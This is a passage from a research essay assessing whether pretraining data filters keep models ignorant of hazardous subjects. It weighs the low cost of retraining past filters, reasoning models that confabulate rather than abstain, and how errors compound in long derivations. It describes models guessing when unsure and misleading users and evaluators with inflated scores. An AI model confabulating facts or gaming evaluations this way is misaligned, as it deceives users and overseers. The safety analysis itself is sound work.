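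Retraining therefore gets more expensive as models grow, but it starts out very cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would take less than $100 of computing. Both estimates assume that somebody already has suitable data. Protein data is easy to get because most sequences are public, but suitable data on written knowledge may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

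In the protein study, when the filter removed only some families of viruses, the models stayed about as good on the remaining families but did not readily work out the missing ones from them. Related data did help with a different task, predicting how mutations affect a protein. Further training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone raised the correlation between the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's predictions and the measured effects in viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model's correlation was still 0.091 higher after the same training.

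### Tests without reasoning

None of these five studies reports training its models to reason, and none had them write a long chain of thought before answering. Most of the tests did not allow one.

| Study | Largest model | Training after pretraining | What the model did in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | No formal instruction training | Chose an option or gave each answer a probability |
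| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", size undisclosed | None reported | Chose an option after seeing a few examples |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Multiple-choice or chat training | Predicted text, chose an option or wrote a chat answer |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | None, apart from fine-tuning to test removal | Predicted the next token |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Fine-tuning on protein data | Predicted parts and properties of proteins |

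The protein models don't write text, so they could not have reasoned in words. The small language models would probably have gained little from writing more, since a model that mistakes bone cysts for bacteria is unlikely to correct itself that way. The low scores are therefore good evidence that filtering removes knowledge a model could otherwise recall, but weak evidence about whether a model could work out that knowledge, because these models were poor at working things out with or without a filter.

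### Why the gap may not keep widening

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. All three compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between them can widen while both improve. The finding therefore doesn't show that filtering would keep the much larger models people worry about ignorant.

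From the smallest protein model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered ones. Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts but were still better at the removed subject than smaller filtered models. The widening gap is only partly good news if the danger depends on what a model can do rather than on how it compares with an unreleased model.

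Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the trend, though they present it as speculation. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text, so filtering makes little difference. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement on virology comes from learning virology itself, which a filtered model can't do from general text. They have not checked whether the trend continues at the scale of the leading models.

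The explanation also depends on how well a model generalises, because that affects what it can learn from general text. A small model may need to read the boiling point of 1-heptanol, while a better one can infer it from those of neighbouring alcohols. As models get better at such inferences, they can learn from ordinary documents some of what used to require specialised ones, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink for that knowledge. The gap must also eventually shrink on any test that the unfiltered model has nearly mastered, if the filtered model is still improving.

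Rathi and Radford consider a similar possibility, which they call U-shaped scaling, where filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. The cause could be the few samples a filter misses, or a few examples that a search tool brings into the prompt. A filter error rate that hardly matters in a small model could therefore matter a great deal in a large one.

Long reasoning could weaken the trend further without any change in the weights. Most of the scaling results measure how well a model predicts text one token at a time, without reasoning first. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can derive when given time. On the web forum LessWrong, a reader discussing the work by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, partly because a developer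 could still monitor what a closed model reads and flag it. This is a reason to keep a second safeguard, but it doesn't show how much the model could derive.

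## What does a reasoning model do when it lacks a fact it needs?

A model that lacks a fact can derive it, abstain or confabulate. Suppose a filter has removed the boiling point of 1-heptanol and a user asks for it. The model could work it out from the boiling points of similar alcohols, say that it doesn't know, or invent a figure, such as 168 °C, and present it as fact. When a model can't derive the fact, it should say that it doesn't know, but reasoning models have often failed to do so.

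Most researchers write about "hallucination", which covers any false statement, including a fact the model learned but misremembered. "Confabulation" is narrower and covers only what the model made up. Tests can rarely separate misremembering from confabulation, because a wrong year looks the same in both cases.

### Why guessing pays

In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore gets an average reward of *p*, while "I don't know" always gets 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. For example, a blind guess among 64 equally likely recipes for an ester gets an average reward of 1/64.

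During training, DeepSeek compares 16 attempts at each question. Suppose eight attempts at the ester question abstain, seven guess wrongly and one guesses correctly. The correct guess gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the other 15 attempts get about −0.26 each, so training discourages abstaining exactly as much as guessing wrongly. If all 16 attempts fail, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) shows that a model can get stuck this way, because if it always gives the same wrong answer, it never gets a reward that would move it towards a better one.

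A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ and abstaining costs nothing, a guess earns on average

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer only if its answer is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure.

Many popular benchmarks don't penalize wrong guesses. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that four of the best known give no credit for declining to answer. Two of them are multiple-choice tests with four options, so a blind guess earns 0.25 on average. Developers who pick the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to pick one that guesses.

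The habit may also spread beyond the questions used in training. Ravikumar describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have, even though the training problems involved no tools.

### Longer reasoning on factual questions

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps models answer factual questions from memory. Fourteen reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, answered questions from three benchmarks without search tools. SimpleQA questions ask for single obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric questions resemble what people type into search engines. FRAMES questions often require several facts, such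 as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They made the models reason longer by raising an effort setting or a token limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when an open model was about to stop.

More reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect on any benchmark. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort. Google's two Gemini models improved more clearly, largely because the smallest token limits had cut them off before they finished reasoning.

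The number of wrong answers changed more, and in both directions. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini. Both changes came mostly from how often the models answered at all:

- **Grok-3 mini:** in 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer at low effort disappeared at high effort, the model had switched to abstaining. It found the right answer in only 6.9%.
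- **gpt-oss-20b:** 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were on questions that the model had declined to answer at low effort.

The share of questions a model gets wrong equals the share it attempts times its error rate on those attempts. Longer reasoning can lead a model to attempt more questions without lowering its error rate. If a model blindly guesses one of 64 recipes on 10% of ester questions, it gets about 0.2% of all the questions right and 9.8% wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to guess on 90% of them, it gets about 1.4% right and 88.6% wrong.

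The chains of thought suggest how reasoning leads a model to answer instead of abstaining. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year a researcher received an honour from AAAI, an AI society. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort it began with "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a list of fellows it could not consult, and concluded that it was "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

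They also found that in SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared an average of 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the answer didn't necessarily appear after fewer tokens. But at high effort, the model did a much larger share of its reasoning after it had a candidate answer.

Reasoning helped when the model had the information. A short chain of thought raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, compared with answering almost immediately. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA, where it scored 3.8% without reasoning and 3.3% with it, probably because it had never learned most of those facts. Reasoning should likewise help a well-filtered model little on the filtered subject, except where the model can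 derive the answer.

Search tools made a similar difference. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% on 200 questions that required hard-to-find information, and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and increased its wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

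### Questions that have no answer

Zhao and colleagues' questions all had known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle questions they should not answer definitively. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 such questions, some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The researchers created some of the questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary maths and science problems. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time.

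Across the 20 models tested, size made almost no difference to how often they abstained. To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: a DeepSeek model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where they were otherwise stronger. They often made up the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

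Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The chains of thought often included doubts that were missing from the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer may miss a useful warning.

A system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, worked better. When it described when a model shouldn't answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without declining many more of the answerable questions. This suggests that habit is part of the problem, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a model's underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

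Most of these questions differ from the gaps a filter creates because nobody could answer them as written. The closest match is a set of questions about events after a model's training, which have answers the model could not have read. On this set, models that were more accurate elsewhere tended to abstain less.

### Is reasoning training to blame?

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the effect of reasoning training on hallucination depends on the recipe. They consider a recipe complete if developers first fine-tune the model on written examples of long reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning. All four models trained this way were more accurate on factual questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

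Incomplete training recipes usually lowered scores. One model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Five models trained only on examples of reasoning, mostly by distillation, each lost an average of 0.4 to 9.6 points across the two benchmarks.

Li and Ng disagree, based partly on the same models. They found that DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on three other benchmarks. They examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), treats the effect of complete recipes as an open question.

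These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Yao and colleagues measured accuracy, which treats abstentions and wrong answers the same. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 questions right before reasoning training, gets 36 wrong and abstains on 40. Afterwards it gets 28 right, gets 62 wrong and abstains on 10. It is now more accurate but gives many more false answers. The benchmarks also differ. In one of Li and Ng's tests, the model chooses between two candidate answers, which is different from recalling a fact.

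Much of the evidence against reasoning training also comes from models trained only to imitate written reasoning, a method that Yao and colleagues agree tends to do harm. Four of Li and Ng's six comparisons and both comparisons in AbstentionBench use such models.

Stronger evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models released with a copy from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during the earlier post-training stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. So a full training recipe can probably help a model recall facts it has learned, but rewarding only correct answers still makes it less likely to abstain.

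Li and Ng propose rewarding each sentence of the chain of thought according to whether a reference text supports it, which reduced hallucination in their experiments. This method would be awkward to use on a filtered subject because the reference texts are the documents the developer wanted to keep away from the model. The developer would have to train on other subjects and hope that the model's caution carried over to the filtered one.

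### The leading models of late 2026

Some newer models are much better at abstaining. A useful measure is AA-Omniscience, a test from the model-evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to λ = 1. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

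By late 2026, the best scores were well above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' updated version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Easier questions do not explain the improvement, since models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version than on the old one (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

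Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% without a full answer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% without a full answer. When Fable 5.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

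These results fit Ravikumar's view that training models to be honest has narrowed the gap. The error rates in Zhao et al. and Kirichenko et al. are therefore a poor guide to the best current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how often a model guesses when it should abstain.

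More reasoning still seems to add little factual knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting and 67% at the next highest. Leading models also remain better at reasoning than at recall. On HLE-Diamond, a test of expert-level questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half.

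### When a guess looks like a derivation

None of these studies tested filtered models. The facts their models lacked were obscure, too recent or missing from the question, whereas a filter removes a whole subject. A filtered model might abstain more readily if the subject's vocabulary is unfamiliar to it. Or it might know enough from neighbouring subjects to invent something plausible, like the small model without medical training text that described bone cysts as bacteria.

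Confabulation is especially hard to spot inside a chain of thought. Suppose one model recalls that 1-hexanol boils at 157 °C and 1-octanol at 195 °C, and averages the two to get the correct figure for 1-heptanol, 176 °C. Another recalls the boiling point of 1-hexanol but not 1-octanol, invents 187 °C for 1-octanol, and gets 172 °C. The two chains look alike because each states two boiling points as facts and averages them, but the second chain's error carries into any later step that uses its result.

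A user who can't check the answer has little reason to prefer 176 °C to 172 °C. Asking several times helps somewhat. Zhao and colleagues took up to 15 answers to each question from each of five models and kept the most common one. All five models gave fewer wrong answers, and GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points. But this was mostly because the most common answer was more often "I don't know", and accuracy barely improved for most of the models. Disagreement between answers is a useful warning, but a model can also make the same mistake every time.

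Wrong answers mislead users much less when they can check them. Anyone with some heptanol and a thermometer can measure its boiling point, so they can catch a wrong answer with one measurement. In the ester example, if the model's best guess is right half the time, starting with that guess reduces the average number of experiments from about 32 to about 17. A model that guesses is more helpful to these users than one that abstains. Confabulation therefore keeps filtered knowledge from users mainly where checking is slow, expensive or dangerous.

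Guessing can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose a filtered model declines all 100 questions on a four-option test at low effort, then guesses on all of them at high effort. Its score rises from 0 to about 25, as if reasoning had recovered a quarter of the missing knowledge, though it knows no more than before. Zhao and colleagues and Ravikumar both recommend reporting abstentions and wrong answers as well as accuracy, which would reveal the switch from abstaining to guessing. Abstentions can also hide partial knowledge. A cautious model may decline to answer when it is 40% sure, so an evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get from it should also ask for its best guess.

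## How fast do errors build up in a long scientific derivation?

Estimating the boiling point of 1-heptanol from those of neighbouring alcohols takes only a few steps. Deriving a complete laboratory procedure from general chemistry could take dozens or hundreds, and one bad step can make everything after it wrong. Longer derivations are therefore less reliable. How quickly reliability falls with length depends on whether mistakes are independent and whether the model corrects them.

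### One probability for every step

Suppose a derivation has *n* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. If the model never repairs a mistake, and a single mistake ruins the answer, the whole derivation is right with probability

*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, a 100-step derivation is right 37% of the time. To find the length at which the chance of success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

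*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

The model has an even chance of success at about 69 steps and an 80% chance at about 22. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, so that *p* = 0.999, it has an even chance at about 693 steps.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used this formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed to fail at long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes his argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula also implies that small improvements in *p* are very valuable. Raising *p* from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the even-chance length from 34 steps to 69, and another half a percentage point doubles it again to 138. On a test of single steps, the same progress would appear to slow, because the second gain is half the size of the first.

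### Does the failure rate stay the same?

If a model fails at a constant rate, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. Ord applied this idea to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. A constant rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR found a bigger gap on software tasks, where the 80% length was a sixth to a quarter of the 50% length.

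Ord later concluded from curves like these that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this doesn't follow, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent fails at 0.5% of steps in half its tasks and at 5% of steps in the other half, and neither rate changes. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 9 steps and to 50% at about 35, a ratio of 4. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because most of the long tasks that succeed are from the easier half.

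Running the same task several times gives more information, since two runs of a hard task tend to fail together. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models. But the results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in a newer release of the data the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A better test is to make the same task longer and see how the failure rate changes.

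### Long sums with everything supplied

Sinha and colleagues did this with a simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. For example, if the total is 50 and "apple" is worth 12, the new total is 62.

The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required, and the list of words supplied the plan, so only the execution could go wrong. Sinha and colleagues designed the task this way because they suspected that models failing on long puzzles had the knowledge and plan they needed but made mistakes in execution. Others had taken those failures as evidence that models can't really reason.

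The models soon made mistakes when they had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first addition, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*.

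To find out why, the researchers made up conversation histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy on the 100th turn. They counted an answer as right if the model had correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It makes sense for a system trained to continue text, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

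Reasoning training removed this effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it contained only correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn. If that is the main reason, the benefit may be smaller within a single long derivation, where the model's earlier mistakes stay in its context.

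Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without a chain of thought, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. At an 80% accuracy threshold, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. These are all 2025 models, so pure execution is probably an even smaller obstacle for the leading models of late 2026. But adding two-digit numbers is much easier than a typical step in a scientific derivation.

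### A few hard steps

The simple formula also treats every step as equally likely to go wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this with two puzzles, again giving the model the strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The researchers asked for one move at a time and showed the model only the current position, so that seeing its earlier mistakes could not cause new ones.

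On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, it almost always got most moves right, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. A model that is 99.9% accurate on 190 moves and 10% accurate on five will almost never finish, although its average accuracy is nearly 98%. The hard moves also differed between models, so which moves are hard seems to depend more on the model than on the puzzle.

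Arbuzov and colleagues make a more hopeful argument from the same kind of unevenness. They propose that only a few tokens in a text involve decisions that matter, while the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and context. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key decisions, the probability of a correct text is roughly

(1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*₁ is the error rate on key tokens and *e*₂ the much lower rate on the others. Suppose a 1,000-token derivation contains 10 key decisions, each with a 5% risk of error, and the other tokens are safe. It is right 60% of the time. If a derivation twice as long contains 20 key decisions, it is right 36% of the time, but if it contains only 12, it is right 54% of the time.

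Clustering alone doesn't help. Reliability falls more slowly only if key decisions become rarer as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together. In science, a long derivation might well need a new decision every few lines, such as which approximation to use or which side reaction to ignore.

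### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

In the simple formula, an answer is either right or wrong. But the size of an error also matters, since a chemist may be happy with a boiling point that is two degrees off. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies how the size of an error changes along a chain of thought.

Their example is a model that has learned single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition, but has never seen a problem like 7 × 26. With a chain of thought, it can work out 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. Each of these questions is familiar, but a wrong answer to one changes the later ones. If the model answers 16 for 7 × 2, it then multiplies 16 by ten and ends up with 202, even though it does every other step correctly. A chain of thought helps when the benefit of easier questions outweighs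 the harm from errors that carry into later steps.

The damage depends on how strongly each step passes on the errors it receives. In the simplest case, if each step multiplies an incoming error by *r* and adds a new error of its own, the errors after *K* steps grow in proportion to

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᴷ⁻²

For a chain of 11 steps, this comes to about 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if *r* is 1, and 1,023 if *r* is 2.

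The arithmetic in a derivation can shrink or amplify an error. Suppose a model estimates the boiling point of 1-heptanol by averaging those of 1-hexanol and 1-octanol. If its value for 1-hexanol is correct but it uses 199 °C instead of 195 °C for 1-octanol, averaging halves the error, and the estimate is only 2 degrees too high. Suppose the model instead extends the series upwards from 1-pentanol (138 °C) and 1-hexanol (157 °C), adding the difference between them at each step. If it starts with 160 °C for 1-hexanol, the error grows from 3 degrees to 6 for 1-heptanol and 9 for 1-octanol. Repeated squaring amplifies errors much faster, because each squaring roughly doubles a small percentage error. If the starting value is 1% too high, the result after ten squarings is more than 26,000 times too large.

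Zhang and colleagues prove that tiny errors can lead to arbitrarily large ones if a small change in a step's input can abruptly change its output. For example, a small error about whether a mixture is acidic might lead a model to choose an entirely different reaction. Their theory covers only questions that the chain would answer correctly if every intermediate answer were correct, so it doesn't explain how a model finds a sound plan.

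### Rechecking and voting

All these estimates improve if the model corrects its mistakes. A model that errs in 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, without spoiling any correct steps, has an effective error rate of 0.1%. The length of derivation it has an even chance of getting right rises from 69 steps to 693.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) derives that reliability falls exponentially along a single unbroken chain, and concludes that long reasoning must be split into shorter segments with resets between them. But the proof assumes that each step erases a fixed share of the difference between right and wrong paths, and that the model never backtracks. Reasoning models backtrack constantly, so the result is weak evidence about them.

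Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, counted how often a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model corrected itself. They gave it 80 physics problems, 100 times each, and searched its chains of thought for phrases such as "Let me recalculate". The model corrected itself about 24 times per attempt. Further reinforcement learning on quantum field theory barely changed that average, but corrections rose from 12.9 to 20.6 in successful attempts and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 in failed ones. Failed attempts still contained more corrections, so frequent backtracking is a poor sign that an answer is right. A model may backtrack repeatedly because it can't find the error.

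An outside check can help. In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), a verifier compares a small model's physics solution with the correct one, identifies the first wrong step and explains the mistake. The model then tries again. This is useful for training, but someone trying to recover a filtered fact has no correct solution to give the verifier.

Voting needs no answer key. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the puzzle into single moves and sampled answers for each one until some answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. They also discarded replies with warning signs, such as bad formatting. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

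*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If *p* is 0.99 and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 34%. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning training were enough.

By the same formula, voting makes things worse when *p* is too low. If *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three and only 2% with a lead of ten. This happened at the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini never finished the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side when it used voting alone. It finished in 76% of attempts when it forecast eight moves ahead wherever its first answers disagreed, and the vote combined forecasts from neighbouring positions. A bad move that looked fine by itself could lead to an obvious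 contradiction a few moves later.

Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote across samples on the final total of a long sum barely increased the length models could handle. Checking each step separately works much better, but someone must first divide the task into steps. That is easy for a puzzle with a known strategy but much harder for a new derivation.

Filtering can create an error that voting won't remove. If a model has the wrong boiling point for 1-octanol, say 187 °C, it will reach the same wrong estimate for 1-heptanol in almost every sample, and the vote will be nearly unanimous. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise argue that reasoning slips vary between samples, while gaps in knowledge make every sample fail in the same way. Looking ahead might still reveal the false premise if it contradicts something else the model has learned, such as the steady rise in boiling points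 along the alcohol series. If nothing else the model has learned constrains the filtered fact, there may be no contradiction to find.

### Physics and chemistry, step by step

Most of the evidence about very long chains comes from puzzles and arithmetic, because software can generate those tasks at any length and check every step. The scientific derivations that researchers have graded step by step are much shorter. When Woodward and colleagues stripped repetition and abandoned attempts from chains of more than 10,000 tokens, 5 to 15 logical steps remained. At 99% accuracy per step, a 15-step derivation would succeed 86% of the time. If a model often fails at derivations this short, some of its steps must be far less reliable than 99%.

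In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found many such failures among 11,586 Olympiad-level physics problems. Three AI judges divided each solution into its main steps and graded each step, without requiring the model to follow the textbook method. Claude Opus 4.6 got 28.1% of the final answers right, compared with 48.5% for students who had won first prizes in physics contests. The model earned 49.6% of the marks for individual steps, and its first error came at step 2.48 on average.

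In a sample of 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6, about two thirds came from setting up the problem, where the model misunderstood the physical situation, applied the wrong law or misread a diagram. Algebra errors accounted for 18% and numerical mistakes for 6%. The setup errors come early and don't look like small slips building up. Some of this difficulty is specific to problems with diagrams, and newer models should do better, but the pattern suggests that choosing the right premises can be harder than calculating from them.

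Chemistry derivations can be graded more strictly, because software can check many intermediate claims, such as how many rings a molecule has. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,620 problems and required them to state such claims in a fixed format. When deciding whether two written formulas described the same molecule, the models answered correctly 86.9% of the time, but all their intermediate claims matched the reference in only 29.9% of cases. A wrong step therefore doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, perhaps because the error was harmless or because the model reached its answer another way. The simple formula would have predicted far more failures than occurred.

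On other tasks, assuming that errors are independent would have predicted too few failures. The models improved a single physical property of a molecule in 83.5% of attempts. If two improvements were independent and equally difficult, the models should have managed both about 70% of the time, but they did so only 9.8% of the time. A change that improves one property can easily damage another. Guo and colleagues attribute many of the failures more to losing track of the molecule as it changes than to missing chemical knowledge. In support, they found that making DeepSeek-V3.2 fill in the intermediate steps raised its average success on these optimisation tasks from 15.9% to 31.5%.

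*ChemArgus* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that gives partial credit for each correct point in a chemistry derivation. Software checks the structures, and an AI judge grades the explanations. None of these studies covers biology, and none filtered the models' training data.

### Missing premises

Training can clearly make models better at carrying out a derivation, but its effect on the facts a derivation starts from is less clear. In the quantum field theory study, reinforcement learning reduced factual errors more than any other kind. On the 20 problems that improved most, wrong attempts fell from 1,378 to 480, and major factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. Mathematical mistakes were about as frequent in the remaining wrong attempts as before.

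This doesn't show that reasoning training can supply missing facts. Woodward and colleagues also counted misread questions and contradictions of earlier results as factual errors. Their model had presumably read a good deal of physics in pretraining, so it could learn to recall that knowledge more reliably. It also practised on problems from the subject they tested, and a developer who had filtered a subject would be unlikely to train the model on problems about it.

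Better execution can't replace a missing fact. If somebody deleted one word's value from the running-sum dictionary and left no clue to it, even a model that added perfectly would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting the right total.

For a derivation with *n* ordinary steps and *m* missing facts, each of which the model guesses correctly with probability *q*, the chance of success becomes

*p*ⁿ × *q*ᵐ

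Suppose a derivation has 100 steps and depends on three missing facts, each of which general knowledge has narrowed to two equally likely values. With a per-step accuracy of *p* = 0.99, the derivation succeeds 4.6% of the time. With *p* = 0.999, the success rate rises to 11.3%. Flawless execution brings it to 12.5%, and only a better chance of guessing the facts can raise it further.

A more capable model may be able to derive some of those facts. Each derivation adds a few steps to the chain, but if the model is reliable, those steps add little risk of error.

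## Do reasoning gains carry over to sciences that need experiments?

Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer in seconds. In chemistry and biology, confirming an answer often takes an experiment. Models whose reasoning training used only mathematics also get better at answering many science questions, because they make better use of facts they have already learned. When an answer depends on a measurement the model was never given, better reasoning can improve its guess, but someone still has to test that guess.

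### Rewards without a verifier

A verifier suits reinforcement learning because it is easy to run, consistent and hard to game. DeepSeek could grade 16 attempts at each question because comparing two numbers takes almost no compute. Grading 16 recipes for an ester the same way would mean running 16 reactions.

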